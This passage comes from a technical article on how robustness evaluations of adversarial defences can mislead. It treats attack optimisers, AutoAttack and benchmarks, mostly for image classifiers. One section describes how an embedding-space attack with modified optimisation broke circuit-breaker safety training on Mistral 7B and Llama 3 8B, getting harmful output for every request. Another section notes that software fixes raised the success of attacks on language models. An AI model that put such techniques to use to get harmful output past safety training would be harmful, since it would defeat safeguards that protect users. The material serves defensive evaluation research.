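The model trained with extra images lost 3 points, the same as the older model, so its gain over that model was unchanged. Adversarial interpolation training had the highest reported accuracy of the 25 models but ranked 17th under AutoAttack.

This is strong evidence that weak attacks produced some of the reported gains. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the optimiser itself, meaning the gradient normaliser, momentum and step size. AutoAttack also uses other losses, targets particular wrong classes and includes a gradient-free search, and any of these could account for a large fall in measured robustness.

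### The same loss with different steps

*Reliable evaluation* also compares Auto-PGD with six fixed-step attacks on 43 models. This comparison comes much closer to isolating the optimiser, because all seven attacks used the same loss, 100 steps and five restarts.

With cross-entropy loss, the median gap in measured accuracy between the strongest and weakest of the seven attacks was 1.9 points across the 43 models. The gap exceeded 5 points on 10 models and was 13.7 points at its largest. Much of the gap comes from the extreme step size of 2ε. Without momentum, raising the step size from ε/10 to ε/4 never changed accuracy by more than 3.3 points.

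Momentum mattered even less, changing accuracy by at most 1.2 points on any model at a step size of ε/4. This result suggests that momentum alone seldom changes a robustness result by much. It is better evidence about white-box attacks than the transfer experiments, because white-box success rates in those experiments were already close to 100%. The tests used Auto-PGD's form of momentum, so a running sum of normalised gradients might behave differently.

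On a few models, though, the step size alone could determine whether a defence seemed to work. The table compares Mądry and colleagues' model with the bilateral model from the previous table, both attacked using the DLR loss and no momentum.

| Step size | Mądry and colleagues | Bilateral adversarial training | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε/10 | 46.5% | 61.4% | +14.9 |
| ε/4 | 46.3% | 53.8% | +7.5 |
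| 2ε | 48.1% | 38.2% | −9.9 |

A researcher who chose ε/10 would report a 15-point gain, and one who chose 2ε a 10-point loss. The attack and threat model are otherwise the same across the rows. The bilateral model is the most extreme of the 43, so it shows that the third step of the argument can hold, not that it usually does.

The robot-policy sweep is another case where the step size alone had a large effect.

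### A tuned attack on 12 robust models

The 2020 survey includes many models that later researchers would consider broken. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) tested 12 stronger ones from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. Nine classify CIFAR-10 images and three ImageNet images.

They started from the Fast Minimum-Norm attack and used it to look for the smallest L-infinity perturbation that changes the predicted label. Like Decoupled Direction and Norm, the attack shrinks each image's size limit while the image fools the model and grows it while it doesn't. Images whose perturbation ends up no larger than ε count as errors at that ε, so one run gives the measured accuracy for every budget.

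Mura and colleagues then tuned the attack separately for each model:

1. Choose one of 12 combinations of loss, optimiser and step-size schedule.
2. Run the attack with eight different settings, such as different step sizes and momentum factors.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts the median perturbation size from the settings.
4. Use the predictions to choose 24 more settings, updating the model after each run.
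5. Keep the settings with the smallest median, and rank the 12 combinations by it.

In a timing test with 128 images and 200 steps per run, tuning one combination took about 263 seconds, so tuning all 12 would take under an hour per model.

On separate test images, the top-ranked combination lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 points more than the untuned attack did on all 12 models. Loss, optimiser and schedule could all change at once, so these drops don't seem to show which one mattered. On three of the CIFAR-10 models, however, one of the top three combinations kept the original loss, plain gradient descent and the original schedule.

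| Model | Untuned attack | Tuned, same loss and schedule | Top-ranked combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-106-16 | 68.0% | 66.1% | 66.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 67.2% | 64.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 63.5% | 60.9% | 59.6% |

On these models, most of the improvement came without a new loss. The remaining possible explanations are the step size, the momentum, a few smaller settings and probably the normaliser, since the new version replaces L2 normalisation with sign steps.

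Tuning gained much less over Auto-PGD, which needs no tuning. With the better of its two losses, Auto-PGD came within 1.4 points of the top-ranked combination on every model and beat it on four. The attacks may also have been tuned for the wrong perturbation size. The median perturbations on CIFAR-10 were about 11/255 to 13/255, but the reported accuracies are for 8/255. On two models, the combination with the smallest median was the weakest of the top three at 8/255.

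### Circuit breakers for language models

Measured robustness changed much more for a defence for language models. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) retrained models so that the internal activations behind a harmful answer turn in an unrelated direction, which should stop the model from completing the answer. Robustness here means that attacks rarely produce harmful output.

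One of the nine attacks used to test circuit breakers changes the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input inside the model. The attacker can change these numbers without limit, and the result doesn't have to correspond to real text. This attack succeeded on 92.1% of harmful requests against an ordinary version of Mistral 7B and 80.4% against Llama 3 8B. With circuit breakers, the rates fell to 15.7% and 9.6%.

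Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the test with a modified attack.

| Attack on the defended model | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 outputs judged per request | 100% | 100% |

The original result was suspicious even before the new attack. Schwinn and Geisler point out that, in other domains, an attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed. A similar objection applied to the 70% accuracy reported on MNIST at ε = 0.7.

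Attack success rose by about 42 points on both models with the first modification, but it is unknown how much of that rise came from the optimiser. Schwinn and Geisler found the original attack very sensitive to its learning rate, so they replaced raw gradient steps with sign steps. They kept the same learning rate, but it scales the two kinds of step differently, so the steps changed in length as well as direction.

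Schwinn and Geisler also changed the starting point of the search, because the defended models had been lapsing into meaningless repetition after producing the attack's target text. Those runs could count as failed attacks even though the optimisation had succeeded. They report only the combined effect of the two changes, so some of the 42 points may be due to the new starting point rather than the optimiser.

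The last modification changes how the evaluation counts success. The new attack produces an output after every five steps and succeeds on a request if an automated judge classifies any of the 20 outputs as harmful. This partly improves the search, because each output comes from a different perturbation and an effective one may appear before the end of the run. But it also creates 20 chances for the judge to wrongly flag a harmless output. If the judge did this 1% of the time, independently for each output, it would flag at least one of 20 harmless outputs about 18% of the time.

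Schwinn and Geisler checked the judge's labels by hand. Among 20 randomly chosen outputs, they found one that the judge had wrongly labelled harmful, though other outputs for the same request were in fact harmful. Among 20 that the judge had labelled harmless, three were harmful. These samples are too small to give a precise error rate, but they give no sign that the judge's mistakes produced the result.

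The modified attack also succeeded on every request against three models without circuit breakers. Under this threat model, the defence therefore showed no advantage, whereas the original evaluation had reported one of more than 70 points. Because the attack was adapted to the defence as well as better optimised, this result is stronger evidence that a reported robustness gain can depend on the attack used to measure it than that it can depend on the optimiser alone.

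Neither team considers the embedding attack realistic against a model that users can reach only through text. Zou and colleagues had called it unrealistically strong in their paper, and Schwinn and Geisler regard it mainly as a threat to models with public weights and as a check on other robustness claims. The re-evaluation doesn't directly test the defence's results against ordinary text attacks. The defence's developers had released their code and models and, according to Schwinn and Geisler, helped with the re-evaluation.

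### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, a different team (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained image classifiers by rewarding correct guesses. The network guesses a label for each training image, half the time uniformly at random and otherwise by sampling from its own predicted probabilities. Training makes the correct guesses more likely. The table compares one of these networks with an ordinary supervised network on CIFAR-10, neither of them trained on adversarial examples.

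| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| L2, ε = 7.0, 250 steps | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| L-infinity, ε = 8/255, 100 steps | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| L-infinity, ε = 16/255, 100 steps | 0.29% | 4.18% |

An advantage of 51 points under the L2 attack shrinks to 2.4 points under the L-infinity attack at 8/255. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the sign function, which discards the gradient information that reinforcement learning disrupts. But the two attacks differ in norm, budget, normaliser and number of steps, so it is unclear which difference shrank the advantage. Their explanation is also incomplete, because the L2 attack divides each gradient by its length and so also ignores its overall size.

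The two sets of allowed perturbations do overlap in a useful way, however. If each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values changes by 16/255, the L2 length of the perturbation is

√3072 × 16/255 ≈ 3.48.

Every perturbation within the L-infinity budget of 16/255 is also allowed under the L2 budget of 7.0. The sign attack left the reinforcement-learning network with 4.18% accuracy, so the network's true robust accuracy under the L2 budget can't be higher than that. The L2 attack's figure of 55.77% was therefore at least 51 points too high.

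Another experiment supports a similar conclusion without changing the norm or the budget. Zou and colleagues computed L2 perturbations on the supervised network and applied them to the reinforcement-learning network, whose accuracy fell to 8.29%, compared with 48.84% when the attack used that network's own gradients. The 48.84% should match the 55.77% in the table, so the two experiments may have used different copies of the network, but the 7-point difference is too small to affect either conclusion.

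The L2 attack's 250 steps of length 0.3 add up to 75, more than ten times the budget, so a lack of distance doesn't explain its failure. On the supervised network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reinforcement-learning network, the similarity fell as low as about −0.2, so successive steps partly cancelled. Either overshooting steps or a gradient that changes erratically over short distances would produce this pattern. Running the same L2 attack with smaller or shrinking steps would help distinguish between the two explanations.

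Zou and colleagues recognise that the training makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. They still see a practical benefit, because an attacker would need something better than standard PGD. The benefit seems small, because an attacker with the training data could train the supervised network in about 20 minutes on one GPU, compared with 300 minutes for the defence, and use it to compute perturbations that work on the defended network.

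The results are better when both kinds of training include adversarial examples. At 8/255, the sign attack left the reinforcement-learning version with 38.49% accuracy and the supervised version with 25.08%. Reinforcement learning was also ahead under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, by 32.41% to 19.55%. Because the gain appears under such different attacks, it is less likely to be an artefact of the attack. On CIFAR-100, however, the supervised version was slightly ahead under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, by 19.02% to 17.95%.

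### Objections about the size of the effect

Most of these models could be called unusual, and the optimiser made little difference to the measured robustness of the model of Mądry and colleagues, which uses ordinary adversarial training. Under cross-entropy, the seven attacks with different steps gave accuracies within 1.9 points of one another. An effect of that size can't explain a claimed gain of 10 points, but it could explain a small one, and 3 of the 16 gains claimed over that model were below 3 points.

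It is also hard to know in advance which models are ordinary, and a defence's name is not a reliable guide. Three of the defences that lost their advantage in the 2020 survey have "adversarial training" in their names.

The choice of loss may well affect measured robustness more than the optimiser does. On average across the survey's 43 models, the loss changed accuracy by more than five points and the step-size schedule by only one or two. On the model of Mądry and colleagues, however, measured accuracy was 1.5 points higher with DLR than with cross-entropy, so the loss and the optimiser had effects of similar size.

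Floris, Mura and colleagues found an even larger effect with an earlier version of the tuned minimum-norm attack, in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*. They tested nine robust CIFAR-10 models with various optimisers and schedules. Average accuracy was 64–68% with a loss based on logit differences and 83–96% with cross-entropy. Every individual result is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that each came from only 50 images. The differences between optimisers with the logit loss may therefore be noise, but the gap between the two losses is far too large to be noise.

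Even so, cross-entropy can't be the whole cause. In the later tests by Mura and colleagues, on what appear to be the same nine models, Auto-PGD averaged 67.2% with cross-entropy and 65.8% with DLR. Cross-entropy was a poor choice in the earlier attack but a reasonable one in Auto-PGD, so the loss and the optimiser can't be judged entirely separately. An experiment that varies only the loss may give a different result with another optimiser, and vice versa.

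The effect of adapting an attack to the defence is harder to measure. Rescaling the logits made attacks on defensive distillation work again, and longer runs with many restarts broke several models trained with logit pairing. Schwinn and Geisler chose their starting point for attacking circuit breakers after seeing how the defended models behaved. The 2020 survey can't be used for comparison, because it deliberately ran AutoAttack without adapting it to individual defences. An attack designed for a particular defence might lower many of the survey's figures further.

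Changing the perturbation budget ε usually affects measured robustness more than changing the optimiser. On the four CIFAR-10 networks that Zou and colleagues attacked with sign steps, doubling ε from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered accuracy by 26 to 35 points. On each of the survey's 43 models, attacks with the same loss but different steps differed by at most 23 points. When comparing two papers, it therefore helps to check the norm and ε before the optimiser.

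This doesn't weaken the argument about reported gains, since a larger budget lowers the true robust accuracy, while a better optimiser only measures it more closely. Measurement error can also be about as large as the effect of the budget. For JEM-10, a randomised CIFAR-10 classifier, the survey took a reported accuracy of about 47.6% at 8/255 from the developers' results, and AutoAttack reduced this to 9.9%. At 4/255, AutoAttack left 48.0%, so the original evaluation had made the classifier look about as robust at 8/255 as it was under AutoAttack at half that budget.

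## How far an attack falls short of the worst case

A stronger attack can show that an earlier one missed adversarial examples, but not how many the stronger attack itself misses. To estimate that number, an evaluator has to compare the attack with other attacks, exact solvers or certified lower bounds.

### Other attacks, exact solvers and certified bounds

Suppose one pixel can change by δ between −1 and 1, and the true class leads its only rival by the margin

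m = 1.5 − max(δ, 0) − max(−δ, 0).

Each "max" term is a ReLU, a common building block of image classifiers that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The lowest margin is 0.5, at δ = 1 and δ = −1, so no allowed change makes this model misclassify the input.

- An attack moves to δ = 1, finds a margin of 0.5 and fails. The failure proves nothing about the values of δ it didn't try.
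- A simple certification method calculates the range of each term separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove robustness, because the two terms can't both equal 1 at once.
- An exact solver splits the problem into cases. If δ is positive, the margin is 1.5 − δ, and if it is negative, the margin is 1.5 + δ. Neither falls below 0.5, which proves that the model is robust.

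A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ such cases. Solvers rule out most of them without checking each one, but the computation needed still limits solvers to small networks or easy inputs.

| Comparison | What it establishes about true robust accuracy | Size of network |
|---|---|---|
| Another attack | An upper bound | Any that the evaluator can run |
| Exact solver | The exact value, if the solver finishes on every image | Small, typically for MNIST |
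| Certified bound | A lower bound | Larger, but the bound is often loose unless the training was designed for it |

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared PGD, an exact solver and an earlier certification method on a small convolutional network for MNIST. With ε = 0.1 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the network's accuracy under PGD was 95.89%. The exact solver determined whether each test image had an adversarial example and found a true robust accuracy of 95.62%, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for 27 of the 10,000 images. The earlier certification method had guaranteed only 94.18%.

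PGD was therefore very close to the worst case on this network. But the network was trained to be easy to certify, which may also have made it easy to attack, so the gap of 0.27 points is weak evidence about larger networks or ones with masked gradients.

Exact solutions also allow a fair comparison between defences. Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a solver to find the smallest perturbation that fools a small MNIST network. They proved that adversarial training increased the size of this perturbation by a factor of 4.2 on the examples they solved. The increase can't be an artefact of a weak attack, because the solver proves that no smaller perturbation exists.

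Certified bounds can be computed on ImageNet with methods such as randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Its guarantee usually covers L2 perturbations, applies to the voting classifier rather than the original network, and holds only with high probability. For most large classifiers under an L-infinity budget, evaluators can still compare an attack only with other attacks.

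### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack became the usual comparison. It runs four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits ratio, aimed at several wrong classes in turn.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation by repeatedly moving towards a linear approximation of the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, the gradient-free random search.

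The four attacks tend to fail for different reasons. The evaluator also does not choose a step size for any of them, so results from different research groups are easier to compare.

AutoAttack needs more computation on more robust models. In the tests by Scionis and colleagues, it used 195 forward and backward passes per image on a model with 0% accuracy under attack, and 7,566 on one with 77.1%. Judging by these figures, it needs nearly 10,000 passes for an image that survives all four attacks, but very few for most of the images it breaks.

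RobustBench, the public collection of robust models, ranks them by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed ε, measured in the L2 or L-infinity norm. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, June 2026) listed the ranks of several leading models and retested them. These are the models listed in first place for L-infinity attacks.

| Dataset | Budget | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
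|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 74.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 73.6% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.5% | 58.3% |

The last column comes from running a shortened version of AutoAttack on a sample of images, which Wang estimates gives results about half a percentage point above the official ones. Even so, the leading CIFAR-10 model is far more robust than the one trained by Mądry and colleagues, which kept 44.0% accuracy under the full AutoAttack.

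### The optimality index

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, designed a benchmark that measures how close each attack comes to the best result from a large pool. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowed each 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Their optimality index works like this:

1. For each image, record the smallest perturbation with which the attack fooled the model. An image that the model already misclassifies counts as 0.
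2. Draw the robustness curve ρ(ε), the share of images whose recorded perturbation is larger than ε.
3. For each image, take the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool found. These values give the pool's best curve, which reaches zero at a budget ε₀.
4. Calculate the area under each curve from 0 to ε₀. A stronger attack has a smaller area.
5. Compare the attack's area A with the area A* under the best curve:

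index = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A*).

Here ρ(0) is the clean accuracy. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ has an area of ρ(0) · ε₀ and an index of 0.

Take two attacks on three images that the model classifies correctly. The first three columns of numbers are the smallest perturbations found.

| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Area up to ε₀ = 5 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
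| A | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3.33 | 0.71 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| Best of A and B | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.67 | 1 |

Under attack A, accuracy is 100% up to ε = 1, then 67% up to ε = 4, then 33%. The area under the accuracy curve up to ε = 5 is 1 + 2 + 0.33 = 3.33, and the index is (5 − 3.33)/(5 − 2.67) = 0.71. Attack B does better overall, although A finds a smaller perturbation for the first image.

An index of 1 means that an attack matches the best in the pool, which may still be far from the worst case. Suppose a new attack C finds perturbations of 1, 1 and 3. C has an index of 1, ε₀ falls to 3, and A and B both drop to 0.50. B loses its lead even though neither A's nor B's perturbations have changed. A fourth attack could lower C's score in the same way.

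The difference matters most when all the attacks in the pool share a weakness. One of the benchmark's CIFAR-10 models masks its gradients by design, and every attack in the pool relies mainly on gradients. On that model, an attack could match the pool's best and still miss many adversarial examples that a gradient-free search would find.

No attack reached an average index of 100%. For L-infinity perturbations on CIFAR-10, two versions of Auto-PGD scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%. Under the same limit on computation, the older attacks were only a few points behind, with 94.6% for the basic iterative method and 93.2% for ordinary PGD.

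Cinà and colleagues point out that nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient or use the best first-order step for the norm, and that none of the attacks ranked first uses a fixed step size. This fits the experiments on normalisation and step size, but it is only a correlation, because the attacks also differ in their losses and in how they control perturbation size.

The choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. For L1 perturbations on CIFAR-10, the original version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version used five random starts by default instead of one. To find the smallest perturbation, the benchmark runs Auto-PGD at a series of perturbation budgets, and the extra starts used up the allowed passes before the search reached the smaller budgets. Restarts usually strengthen an attack, but here they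 weakened it because the total computation was fixed.

On ImageNet, two versions of Auto-PGD scored 97% and 39.1% for L-infinity perturbations. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to the versions' default losses, which are a difference-of-logits ratio for the better version and cross-entropy for the other. The losses may not be the whole explanation, since the two versions performed about equally well on CIFAR-10.

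### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

The index can also help choose which attacks to combine. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used it to build ensembles from seven minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of Auto-PGD that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. They also allowed random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes.

Their procedure begins with no attacks. At each step, it gives one attack more passes, choosing the option that raises the average index most per added pass. It stops when the total budget is used up or no option helps. They built the ensembles on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others (8 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet). The table shows the number of test models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack.

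| Norm | Index, 4,000 passes | Index, 12,000 passes | Accuracy at the usual ε, 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| L-infinity | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The L2 result is the strongest. At the usual ε, the largest ensemble reduced accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On one ImageNet model trained against L-infinity attacks, accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. AutoAttack therefore overestimated the model's robust accuracy on the images tested by at least 4.8 points.

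The L-infinity result is less clear. The ensemble had the higher index on 10 models, but the average indices were very similar, at about 99.6% for the ensemble and 99.2% for AutoAttack. At the usual ε, accuracy was on average 0.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under the ensemble.

AutoAttack tests one ε at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε for each model and joined the results with straight lines. A straight line lies above the true curve where the curve falls steeply and then flattens, which makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Differences of a few tenths of a point in the index could come from this approximation.

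To test a single ε on a weak model, AutoAttack needs much less computation than the ensemble, because it uses few passes on images where it succeeds early. On one ImageNet model with 2.2% accuracy under L2 attack, it used 372 passes per image, while the smallest ensemble always has a budget of 4,000. To draw a whole curve of accuracy against ε, however, an evaluator must run AutoAttack many times, whereas one run of the ensemble covers every ε.

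Scionis and colleagues suggest using the ensembles to reject weak defences early. They tested one CIFAR-10 model with 4,000 passes and a stronger one with 12,000, and the first model's curve was lower at every ε. More passes could only lower that curve further, so they conclude that the first model is less robust.

Concluding that the second model is truly more robust requires an extra assumption, because its curve is also only an upper bound and a better attack might lower it below the first model's. The early test does show that the first model can't overtake the second when both receive the full 12,000 passes. Proving that the second model is more robust would require a certified lower bound for it. The gap is large, 36.0% against 66.7% at ε = 8/255, so the ranking is probably right.

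The ensembles also contain only gradient-based attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles therefore can't reliably test defences that mask gradients or contain parts without useful derivatives. AutoAttack partly avoids this problem because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Even a perfect attack at one ε wouldn't show which model is more robust at another ε. For example, one of the CIFAR-10 models was trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together, and another against L-infinity attacks alone. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, the largest ensemble left the first with 58.9% accuracy and the second with 70.3%, but at larger budgets the first had higher accuracy.

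Scionis and colleagues ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, 17 moved at least five places under L2 attacks, and all 10 ImageNet models moved at least two under L-infinity attacks. Some movement is inevitable, because at very small budgets the ranking depends mainly on clean accuracy, and when attacks succeed on almost every image, a few images can change a model's rank. But the 11-point gap between the two CIFAR-10 models is too large for these effects to explain.

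Scionis and colleagues propose a Defense Optimality Index to rank models without choosing an ε. They find the smallest perturbation that fools each model on each image. For each image, they take the largest of these values across the models, which gives the curve of an imaginary best defence. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the best defence's curve.

By this measure, the two CIFAR-10 models are almost equal under L2 attacks. The model that was 11 points behind at ε = 0.5 scores 60.4%, and the second model scores 59.5%. The index gives every ε in the range equal weight, which is itself a choice, and someone concerned only with small perturbations would have good reason to prefer the second model. A plot of both curves is more useful than either single number.

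Scores also depend on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first against L-infinity attacks ranked 13th of 20 against L0, 14th against L1 and 16th against L2. Calling it the most robust model would be wrong unless the claim were limited to L-infinity perturbations.

### What a robustness claim should report

Readers of a robustness claim need enough detail to judge how likely the attack was to miss something. For a gradient attack, a useful report would include:

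- **Optimiser settings:** the loss, normaliser, momentum, step size, schedule, starting point and number of steps, as well as the software version. The two scores for Auto-PGD with L1 perturbations show that an attack's name isn't enough.
- **A step-size sweep:** results from about ε/10 to 2ε for L-infinity PGD, on both the new defence and the baseline. A single step size may suit one model better than the other.
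- **Convergence traces:** the loss and the distance moved at each step, together with the accuracy after a run with twice as many steps. These show whether the attack stalled or was still improving when it stopped.
- **Restarts:** the number of runs and how many additional images each one broke. If the last run still breaks new images, more runs would probably lower the accuracy further.
- **Compute:** the forward and backward passes per image, with the cost of tuning listed separately.
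- **A second attack:** preferably one that doesn't use gradients, with a record of which images each attack broke.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that papers compare attacks using different models and unequal amounts of computation, and that public libraries often contain reimplemented attacks that nobody has checked against the original code.

Wang's paper shows why these details matter when a claimed gain is small. Wang replaced the final layer of existing robust models with one that compares an image's features to a typical example of each class. The reported gains ranged from 0.4 points on one CIFAR-100 model to 5.6 points on one CIFAR-10 model.

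To save computation, Wang left out the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, cut Auto-PGD from 100 steps to 40, and used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Wang acknowledges that, as a result, the evaluation misses some borderline images and the measured accuracies are about half a percentage point too high. That error is slightly larger than the smallest reported gain, which is 0.4 percentage points, or 10 of the 2,500 images tested.

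Wang argues that the comparisons are fair because every model faced the same settings. That depends on the shorter attack missing as many images on the original models as on the modified ones, which is doubtful because, as Wang explains, the new layer obscures gradients and makes the output jump. Wang tried to compensate by adding attacks computed on smoother substitute models and keeping Square Attack. Running the full 100 steps on both versions would show whether the shorter attack affected the smaller gains.

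Software errors can also weaken attacks on language models. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a toolbox that corrects errors in earlier implementations, including in how they split text into the units that a model reads. These corrections raised attack success by up to 28% on some models, with the same model weights, data and attack algorithm. A developer who used the older software could therefore have overestimated a model's robustness.

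The toolbox also records the number of model queries, the elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations. These measures are especially useful for text, where there is usually no equivalent of ε to make attacks comparable. The toolbox measures the computation for finding an input separately from that for sampling many outputs, because an attack can need much more computation for one than the other. It also tests the input after every optimisation step, so a successful input from the middle of a run isn't lost.

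Smaller gains in measured robustness need stronger evidence. If a defence is 20 points ahead under several different attacks, running an attack for slightly too few steps is unlikely to change the conclusion. A gain of half a point needs the full test set, longer runs and matched restarts on both models.
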